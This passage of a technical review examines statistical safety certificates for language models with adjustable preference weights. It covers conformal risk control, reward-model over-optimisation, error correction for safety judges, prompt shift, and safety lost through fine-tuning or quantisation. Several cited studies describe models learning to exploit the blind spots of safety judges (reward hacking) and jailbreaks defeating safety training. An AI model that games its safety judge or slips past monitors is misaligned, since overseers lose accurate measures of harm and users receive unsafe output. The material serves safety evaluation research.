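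where α is the largest acceptable loss and losses run from 0 to 1. With 500 questions and α = 0.05, the average measured loss must be at most 0.048. The expected loss on the next question is then at most 0.05, provided that it resembles the past ones.

This method sets a minimum for the user's weight, λ, without testing a grid of values. Since a larger λ can only reduce the loss, users can choose any value above the calibrated one without losing the guarantee. The provider doesn't need access to the networks' parameters, and Overman and Bayati say a few hundred examples are enough for calibration. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 models on the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness and between cost and accuracy.

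The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets and future questions, so an unlucky calibration set can give a value of λ with an expected loss above 0.05. Learn then Test instead limits how often that happens. The loss is also measured relative to the candidate answer the Guardian scores highest, so if every candidate is harmful, choosing that one still gives a loss of zero. An ordinary chatbot writes new text instead of choosing from a list, so the provider would first have to generate several candidates for each request.

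### Searching for the edge of the safe region

Most tests on a uniform grid fall on weights that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It tests controllers for simulated industrial processes, including papermaking, while varying conditions such as sensor noise and delays. A statistical model predicts how well a controller will perform in untested conditions. The method then tests conditions where the predicted performance is close to the safety threshold, where the prediction is uncertain, or that are common in real use.

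The search results go to a second network, which estimates whether the controller is unsafe, meaning it fails in more than 5% of realistic conditions. Jang and colleagues used 500 other controllers, each tested on fresh conditions, to measure how often this network underestimates the risk, and added a safety margin. The system then approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and hands control to a conventional method. Across two simulated plants, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods. The system approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers, and its search needed 152 simulations per controller, about half as many as two of the other methods needed.

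Under the formal guarantee, the chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%, averaged over controllers like those used for calibration. If the system approved only 20% of controllers, half of those could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of all controllers were unsafe, approving every one would satisfy the guarantee. The 4.4% is therefore a result of these experiments and doesn't follow from the guarantee.

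The search is easier to apply to preference weights than the guarantee is. A developer could treat the weights as the conditions, look for weights at which S approaches the threshold, and draw the permitted region well inside that boundary. But calibrating the approval step in the same way would require hundreds of separately trained language models. Testing one model at many different weights can't replace them, because the model's behaviour at one setting is closely related to its behaviour at another. The developer would instead have to test the chosen region with new prompts, because the search is designed to find unusual points and its results don't represent the region as a whole.

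## What reward-model error does to a certificate

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the judge labels every response correctly. But the judge is usually a trained model, and it makes mistakes just as reward models do. The harm from a mistake depends on where the developer uses the score.

### One score in three roles

A learned safety score can affect a certificate in three ways. During training, it is one of the rewards, so it shapes what the model writes. The developer can then use it to measure safety across the simplex and decide where the permitted region should end. It can also determine which responses count as safe or unsafe in the certifying tests.

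If only the training signal is wrong, the model may become less safe, but an accurate judge would detect this. If only the measure used to set the boundary is wrong, the boundary will be misplaced, but an accurate judge would again reject the region. An error in the judge, however, can lead directly to a false certificate.

Using one reward model to train the language model, measure its safety at different preference weights, and judge the final tests leaves no independent check on the reward model's errors. Suppose it gives full safety marks to dangerous medical advice as long as the reply also recommends seeing a doctor. Training makes such replies more common, because they are helpful and lose nothing on safety. Measured safety is then high at the weights where these replies are common, and the replies also pass the final tests. The results agree because they share the same error. Testing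 more responses makes the safety estimate more precise but doesn't correct that error.

HC-RLHF, for example, uses its learned cost model both to guide training and to score the final safety test. Its statistical guarantee therefore applies to the learned cost, and to actual harm only as far as the learned cost matches it.

### A margin for error

Let Ŝ(w) be the safety value according to the score, and suppose it never exceeds the true value S(w) by more than Δ anywhere in the region. The developer can then raise the threshold by Δ:

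if Ŝ(w) ≥ τ + Δ, then S(w) ≥ τ

With a threshold of 0.95 and a Δ of 0.02, every setting must score at least 0.97. Only a score that overrates safety can make the region unsafe, because one that underrates it just makes the region smaller than necessary.

The margin reduces users' choice. If S rises by 0.01 for every 0.02 of safety weight near the boundary, a margin of 0.02 raises the minimum safety weight by 0.04. Where S is nearly flat, the minimum may have to rise much further. A strict threshold can make the margin impossible to meet. With a threshold of 0.99, for example, the same margin would require a score of 1.01, which is above the maximum of 1.

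The obvious way to find Δ is to have people label a sample of ordinary responses and compare their labels with the score. But training changes which responses the model writes, and it favours the ones that the score overrates. Suppose that, before training, the model answers risky prompts in one of three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | True safety | Safety score | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
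| Safe answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsafe answer that the score recognises | 1 | 0 | 0 | 49.9% |
| Unsafe answer that the score overrates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average score is 0.501 and the true average is 0.500, so a Δ of 0.001 seems sufficient. Suppose the developer trains with a weight of 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on helpfulness and a β of 0.1. The overrated answer gets full marks on both goals, so its odds against the safe answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. In the ideal trained model, Ŝ is 0.983 but S is only 0.945. This model would pass a threshold of 0.95 even with the margin added.

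Halving β to 0.05 lets training optimise the score harder. Ŝ then rises to 0.9998, while S falls to 0.55 because the overrated answer now makes up 45% of responses. This is over-optimisation, where the score keeps improving while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will move towards, not just on existing labels.

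### Measurements of over-optimisation

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Their set-up treats the gold score as the truth, so it leaves out any gap between people's labels and what people want.

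In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a safety judge as the reward. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model to lower that probability on harmful prompts and to avoid refusing other prompts. A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the training responses but did not contribute to the reward. The study focused on confident misses, which are harmful responses that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence.

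In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, confident misses were less common in the second half of training than in the first 50 steps, and the fall was statistically clear in seven of them. But in most runs, confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't. As the models became safer, Jev therefore became less reliable at detecting the harm that remained.

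When Lee, Moon and colleagues used a score of 1 or 0 as the reward instead of the probability, confident misses became more common in both runs, which used only the Llama model. A two-valued safety score makes a floor easier to calculate, as explained earlier, but this result suggests it may also make the judge easier to exploit.

These amounts are rough because they depend on Qwen3Guard's labels. In a human audit of responses from late in training, reviewers judged as harmful only 13.3% of those that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had passed.

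*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found less benefit from training against a judge on school mathematics problems. It tested 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where this was recorded, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04. Rewarding answers that were actually correct raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.054 but gave no clear gain for a smaller model, so the judge may not explain the smaller model's lack of progress. Models exploited more accurate judges less.

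A judge's overall accuracy may still be a poor guide to which of its flaws a model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compared accuracy with "exposure", a measure based on how often the untrained model makes a certain kind of error and how often the judge accepts it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, exposure scored 0.595 higher than accuracy, so accuracy can't have done better than chance. In one test, the judge accepted every answer written in a certain format, but the model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

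Reward-model error is a particular problem when certifying a region of preference weights, because the weights affect how often the language model writes each kind of response. A flaw in the reward model could be harmless at one setting of the weights and heavily exploited at another.

### Reward models under preference shift

Reward models can also fail on unfamiliar comparisons even when nothing is optimised against them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of human or AI preferences and tested them on other sets about the same broad goal. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained strong models on the original labels. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original labels agreed with each dataset's labels about which of two responses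 was more harmless.

| Training data | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF is 89.3% accurate on held-out data from the same source, but only 64.9% accurate on Anthropic Harmless. Most of that drop reflects the difficulty of Anthropic Harmless, since even a model trained on it reaches only 72.5%. The PKU-SafeRLHF model falls 7.7 points short of that model, and the corresponding shortfall on RAIL is 9.9 points. Training on a different dataset doesn't always reduce accuracy, since both of the models trained elsewhere did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the one trained on it.

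Across helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models trained on another dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points lower on average than models trained on the target dataset. Le and colleagues' method keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those it had before this training. The method nearly eliminated the extra loss from using a weaker model's labels, but this larger gap remained.

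The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what "harmless" means. The accuracies also measure only how often the reward models ranked pairs of responses correctly. A reward model can rank 90% of pairs correctly and still badly overrate responses in the rest, so the accuracies don't determine Δ. They do show that accuracy on data like the training set can be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The certificate as a whole has the same problem when users' prompts change.

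### Correcting the judge's count

A developer who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the measured failure rate. Suppose the judge misses 30% of unsafe responses but never flags a safe one. The observed unsafe rate is then 70% of the true rate, so an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.43%. To support a true rate below 1%, the observed rate must be below 0.7%, which raises the number of failure-free responses needed at one weight from 299 to 427.

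More generally, let m be the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If p is the true unsafe rate and q the observed one, then

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

and so

p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f)

This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. It requires the judge to do better than chance, meaning m + f is less than 1.

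False alarms can make a strict threshold impossible to certify. For *SARSteer* (2025), a safety method for models that take audio input, people checked 500 of the judge's labels. The judge had missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so the miss rate m is 1.6% and the false-alarm rate f is 13.7%. An observed unsafe rate of 20% then corresponds to a true rate of about 7.4%. But the observed rate would be about 13.7% for a perfectly safe model and 14.5% for one with a true unsafe rate of 1%. With only 314 safe responses checked, f is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, far too much to tell those two models apart.

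The estimate of m is also uncertain. If the 30% miss rate came from 9 misses among 30 unsafe responses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 49%. With an observed unsafe rate of 1%, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 1.2% to 2%. If the true rate is 1%, people would have to label about 3,000 random responses to find 30 unsafe ones.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into the test. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, calculate the judge's expected count for a model exactly at the limit, and subtract an allowance for sampling error in both the estimates and the main test. A model passes only if the judge's actual count is below this threshold. With enough data, the chance of certifying an unsafe model is close to the error rate chosen for the test.

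The method beats direct testing on the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Its formulas also use a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they are at a limit of 1%. One of their main simulations used a limit of 25%.

### A miss rate that changes across the region

These corrections assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the human-labelled sample and in the main test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checked this assumption by using the same judge to grade two different models. The denominator 1 − m − f was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other on biology questions, but 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics questions. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate one appear worse with high confidence.

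Two settings of one preference-conditioned model would probably differ less than these two separate models. Even so, training can cause large differences. In the example with three kinds of answer, using the same score as the judge gives these results at β = 0.1:

| Safety weight | True unsafe rate | Unsafe rate according to the judge | Share of unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 43% | 23% |
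| 0.7 | 5.5% | 1.7% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.57% | 0.03% | 94% |

The miss rate rises with the safety weight because more weight on safety mainly removes the unsafe answers that are scored as unsafe. The growing share of confident misses in most of the Jev runs fits this explanation. A developer who measured the miss rate at a safety weight of 0.5 and applied the correction at 0.7 would estimate an unsafe rate of 2.2%, less than half the true rate.

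The boundary would also be wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the floor based on the score is a safety weight of about 0.64, where true safety is only 0.89. The correct floor is about 0.71. Any clamp that moves requests onto the floor would give users the setting where this error is most harmful.

### Ensembles and independent judges

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. If three models score a response at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, taking the lowest gives it 0.4, so training reinforces it less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) studies this approach in the gold-model set-up. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), those experiments show that it can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the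 labels are noisy.

Such pessimistic scores work only when the models score the bad response differently. If all three give it 0.9, the lowest score is 0.9 and there is no disagreement to penalise. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. On a test set with 267 harmful responses, Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Jev confidently missed 30. Another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, had a similar miss rate and missed 15 of those same 30. Requiring both to pass a response would therefore have cut the miss rate from 11.2% to 5.6%. If their errors had been independent, only about three misses would have overlapped, and the rate would have fallen to about 1.2%.

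Using a different judge for the final tests prevents training from exploiting that judge directly. But a newer or larger judge may still make the same mistakes. Lee, Moon and colleagues' human audit found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and no other language-model judge they tried, including frontier models, caught more than one. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to a stronger judge wouldn't catch these responses, because Jev was confident about them. Raising the required confidence to 99% cut the confident misses on the test set to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

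Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. The judges were sometimes nearly unanimous but wrong, and averaging their scores didn't fix these errors. People labelled only responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

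### Where to spend human labels

People can grade a small menu of models without a learned judge. The four-model menu described earlier needs 1,748 responses, which is a manageable labelling job. A grid of 861 weights needs more than 250,000, so the developer has to use an automatic judge for most of them and choose where to check its grades.

Human labels are best concentrated near the proposed boundary. In the three-answer example, people grading 299 responses at the mistaken floor of 0.64 would find about 34 unsafe ones, enough to make the error obvious. At a safety weight of 0.9, they would find only one or two. The audit should include responses that the judge passed with high confidence, because checking only uncertain cases would miss the most serious errors. It should also include some weights chosen at random, because an unsafe compromise may lie well inside the region, where the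 score does not reveal it.

Auditors also need enough unsafe responses to test the judge. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied systems where an output must meet two conditions and a separate checker tests for one of them. As a system learned to meet that condition, failures disappeared from the fresh outputs used to test the checker. One checker's measured performance fell from 0.80 to 0.51, close to chance, although it still ranked outputs that met its condition above those that didn't at least 94% of the time. Retraining checkers on the fresh outputs could make them worse. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping examples of such failures in both the audit and the retraining data.

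For a safety judge, those examples could come from earlier models or from low safety weights outside the permitted region. Testing the judge on them shows whether it still recognises familiar kinds of harm, but not how often it misses the harm that remains after training. The developer therefore also needs fresh human labels of outputs from the settings that users can choose.

### Training without a reward model

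Another option is to train without a reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the reward is implicit in how the model's probabilities change. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes SafeDPO as a version of this approach for the constrained problem in Safe RLHF. The approach removes one learned model that could be wrong, but it still relies on the same kind of labels.

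Suppose 95% of people would prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 2.9 points. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the safe response wins only 86% of recorded comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if most annotators miss a dangerous error in a confident answer, training will favour that answer whether or not it uses a separate reward model.

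Training directly on preferences doesn't eliminate over-optimisation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that earlier work observed a similar decline in quality in models trained this way. Direct training also replaces the learned score only during training, so the developer still needs a way to measure safety across the region and a judge for the final tests.

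## What a change of prompts, users or model does to a certificate

A statistical certificate covers only the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose that, at one setting of the preference weights, a model responds unsafely to 0.2% of ordinary prompts and to 40% of adversarial ones, such as jailbreaks. If 1% of prompts are adversarial, the overall unsafe rate is

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.6%

and the model meets a limit of 1%. If the adversarial share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 4.2%, even though the model treats each prompt exactly as before. The rate passes 1% once about 2% of prompts are adversarial.

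### How much a new mix of prompts can matter

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test, Q(x) its probability in use, and u(x) the chance that the model responds to it unsafely. If no prompt becomes more than B times as common, so that Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x, then

unsafe rate in use = Σ Q(x)u(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x)u(x) = B × unsafe rate in the test

In the example, adversarial prompts become ten times as common, so the bound is 6%, while the actual rate is 4.2%. A developer who wants to stay below 1% after any tenfold increase has to certify a rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 failure-free responses instead of 299.

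The bound is very loose when the largest increase affects few prompts. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%. The largest ratio is about 21, so a certified failure rate of 1% would guarantee only that the new rate is at most 21%. But the extra prompts from this subgroup make up just 1% of the new mix, so even if the model failed on all of them, the overall rate would be at most about 2%.

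For prompts that had no chance of appearing in the test, P(x) is zero and no finite B exists. Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak after the test, and it soon accounts for 5% of prompts. As far as the test shows, the model could fail on all of these, so the developer can only say that the overall failure rate is below about 6%, which is the certified 1% on the remaining prompts plus the whole 5%. Testing more prompts from the old mix doesn't improve this figure.

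### Reweighting the test results

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, they can correct for it. The standard correction comes from conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to new mixes by weighting each past example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x). In a test on the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%, the ordinary ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time on the original mix and 82.2% on a shifted one. Weighting by the correct ratios raised the second figure to 90.8%.

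The same idea gives an estimate of the unsafe rate. Suppose the developer tested 3,000 prompts, of which 30 were adversarial, and the model failed on 12 of those 30. Each adversarial result counts ten times and each ordinary one about 0.91 times, so the estimate is roughly 4.2%. It depends almost entirely on the 30 adversarial prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 6.1%. A common formula for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, gives 1,650. But the estimate is only about as precise as one from 500 unweighted responses, because the failures are concentrated in the prompts with the largest ratio. In Pournaderi's analysis, this overlap between failures and large ratios is the worst case for the weighted method.

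The correction depends on knowing the ratios. For free text, somebody has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that limits the resulting loss of coverage to half the average absolute error in the ratios. The same quantity limits the error in a reweighted unsafe rate. If the developer thinks adversarial prompts have risen to 5% when they have risen to 10%, the limit is 5 percentage points. The estimated unsafe rate would be 2.2% instead of 4.2%, so the actual error is 2 points. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes estimating only certain averages that depend on the ratios, which avoids estimating the ratios themselves.

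Testing each type of prompt separately is often simpler. If the certificate gives one limit for ordinary prompts and another for adversarial ones, anyone can calculate the limit for a new mix of the two. The developer still has to assume that future adversarial prompts resemble the tested ones. But attackers adapt, and adaptive tests of merged models have shown how much fixed prompts can miss.

Reweighting can't help when the provider changes the format of every prompt, because none of the old inputs occur any more. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold, which was meant to keep the risk of error within 10%. Rewording the prompts in formal language left the risk at 7.8%. A template that asked for explicit reasoning raised it to 20.3%. Setting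 a new threshold on examples in that template brought it down to 6.7%. The experiment concerns accuracy, not safety, but a provider that edits its system prompt faces the same problem.

### Users who choose the weight

People who want unsafe output can pick the weight that gives the most of it, so the region's worst weight matters, not its average. But even a certificate for every weight can fail if people's choice of weight depends on what they ask. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model has these unsafe rates at two settings:

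| Prompts | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (10% of prompts) | 8% | 0% |
| Weapons (10% of prompts) | 0% | 8% |
| Everything else | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Both settings pass. But if everyone who asks about medicines picks A and everyone who asks about weapons picks B, the overall unsafe rate is 1.6%. The test used the same mix of prompts at each setting, but in use the mix differs between settings.

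To cover this case, the developer can run each test prompt at every setting and count the prompt as a failure if any response is unsafe. For a menu of four models, testing 299 prompts takes 1,196 responses. If there are no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall unsafe rate is below 1%, however users match models to prompts.

The same test is much harder to pass on a grid of 861 weights. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of being unsafe, about 8% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe response on the grid. That figure is realistic for an attacker who tries all 861 settings, but far too high for someone who asks once.

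The model itself can also change the mix. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour affects both who uses it and what prompts they write. A lower safety floor might attract people who had given up on a stricter version, and no test before release could include their prompts. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses a similar problem in credit scoring, where applicants change their behaviour to get past the lender's threshold. Its method adjusts the threshold in steps and controls the risk throughout. A provider could likewise start with a high safety floor and lower it gradually, measuring the unsafe rate on incoming prompts. The paper warns that such adjustment may sometimes never get beyond the safest setting.

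### Updates to the model

A certificate also stops applying when the model changes, even if nobody intended to change its safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with aligned models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. The models complied with more than 52% of the requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with the earlier safety training, and randomly chosen examples weakened their safety even more.

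*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in audio models too. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings that resembled harmful content raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

Several defences reduce this damage. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict parameter changes during fine-tuning to directions that barely affect the model's outputs on harmful prompts it already refuses, and penalise changes in internal features linked to refusal. The table shows the share of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over fine-tuning on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics.

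| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best earlier defence | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 18% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. When harmful examples made up half of the film-review data, the unsafe share on Llama-2-7B was 31% with both constraints and 82% without them.

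These defences make an update less dangerous, but they don't preserve a certificate. If 10% of users' prompts were malicious, the defended Llama-2-7B would have an unsafe rate of about 1.1% from those prompts alone, which is above a limit of 1%. The experiments also used models without preference weights. In a preference-conditioned model, fine-tuning might lower S much more at some weights than at others, so retesting a single weight wouldn't be enough.

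Many providers compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run, and they may not think of this as an update. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that storing Llama-3-8B's parameters in 4 bits raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. Using 4 bits for its internal calculations as well raised it to 25.7%.

Further safety training brought these three rates down to 6.7%, 9.0% and 14.7%. The researchers then added a short training stage that estimates each update from how the model performs when its parameters are slightly changed. This lowered the third rate to 12.3%, left the 4-bit model's rate at 9.0% and raised the uncompressed model's rate to 7.0%. The compressed models remained less safe than the uncompressed one, so the developer has to certify the version that users will get.

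### Conformal Policy Control

The closest published method to a certificate that survives a change of model comes from Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*. It starts with a policy already known to be safe, π₀, and a more useful but untested one, π₁. It then limits how much more likely each response y can become:

π_β(y) ∝ min(π₁(y), β · π₀(y))

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses:

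| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| β = 5 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| β = 10 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Optimised policy | 10% | 60% | 30% |

At β = 5, the careful answer is more common than under either original policy, because the limit removes most of the unsafe answer's probability but only a quarter of the careful answer's. The system can produce a response by drawing one from the optimised policy and accepting it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), repeating until it accepts one. At β = 5, it accepts 60% of draws.

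The method chooses β using past responses from the safe policy, each marked as a violation or not. It weights each response by how much more likely it is under π_β than under the safe policy, as weighted conformal methods do with prompts. The provider can calculate these ratios directly from the probabilities that the two models assign to each response. As a precaution, the calculation includes one imaginary response with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The search raises β from its smallest value until the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit, α, then keeps the last value that passed. This doesn't require risk to always rise with β, which matters because safety may not move in a single direction as preference weights change either.

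Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α) · ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one past response were replaced. With α = 0.05, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 0.06. The proof requires a safe policy that already meets the limit, and policies that all give some probability to the same responses. It also requires exact weights, which the method only approximates in practice. The guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration data, so the risk can be higher for a particular kind of prompt.

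Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data for three prediction tasks, with a limit of 20% on violations. It met the limit, and in some cases the predictions were better than without control. In another test, a language model with 14 million parameters designed short sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on biological molecules. Without control, the share of its sequences that broke the rules soon exceeded 80%. Moderate control, with limits above 60%, slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. A test on medical questions used a related method that filters out doubtful claims instead of controlling the policy. None of these tests resembles a chatbot that must keep its unsafe rate below 1%.

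A provider could apply the method to preference weights by using a thoroughly tested setting as the safe policy and the user's chosen setting as the optimised one. The provider could reuse the labelled responses from the safe setting to help calibrate β for many other settings, which would save much labelling. After an update, the provider could keep the old model as the safe policy and limit how far the new one departs from it.

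But a strict limit requires more data. At β = 5 in the example, the largest weight is about 8.3, so meeting a 1% limit would take at least 825 calibration responses, even if all of them were safe. Long responses are a bigger obstacle. If each token were 5% more likely under the new setting, a 200-token response would be about 17,000 times more likely, and the limit would reject almost all of them. The system would then either need very many attempts or stay very close to the safe setting.

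The limit can also protect against users who match their weights to their prompts. Suppose the system draws one response from the user's chosen setting and, if it rejects that response, uses one from the safe setting instead. No response can then be more than β + 1 times as likely as under the safe setting. If 0.1% of responses from the safe setting are unsafe, then at β = 5 at most 0.6% of all responses are unsafe, whichever settings people choose for whichever prompts. This applies the earlier bound for prompts to responses. It requires no calibration, but it still depends on the mix of prompts used to measure the 0.1%.

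### Monitoring and testing again

Prinster and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a stable mix of prompts, and they suggest monitoring for changes and recalibrating when one occurs. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes how this could work in settings such as clinical trials. When the system detects a sudden change in the patients, it pauses and recalculates the weights on past data. For gradual drift, it gives older data less weight. It also uses the standard treatment at every other step to keep the comparison data up to date. A chatbot provider could similarly send a small share of requests to the safe setting and label the responses.

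Monitoring works well for large, common changes. If people label 500 random responses, a rise in the unsafe rate from 0.6% to 4.2% increases the expected number of unsafe ones from 3 to 21. Rare settings are much harder to monitor. If one request in a thousand uses a certain weight, the provider needs about 299,000 requests to collect 299 responses at that weight. Liu, Tan and colleagues recommended logging the chosen weights, which can at least show when a rare setting suddenly becomes popular.

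An alarm comes only after some users have received unsafe responses. At 100,000 requests a day, an unsafe rate of 4.2% means about 4,200 unsafe responses each day until the provider acts. If a learned judge labels the responses, the monitor also misses any unsafe response that the judge misses, and a reward model's accuracy can fall when preferences shift.

A new test on recent prompts can restore the certificate for the current model and mix, but repeated tests need the same kind of correction as tests of many weights. Over twelve updates, keeping the overall chance of a false pass at 5% requires 546 failure-free responses per weight at each update, instead of 299.
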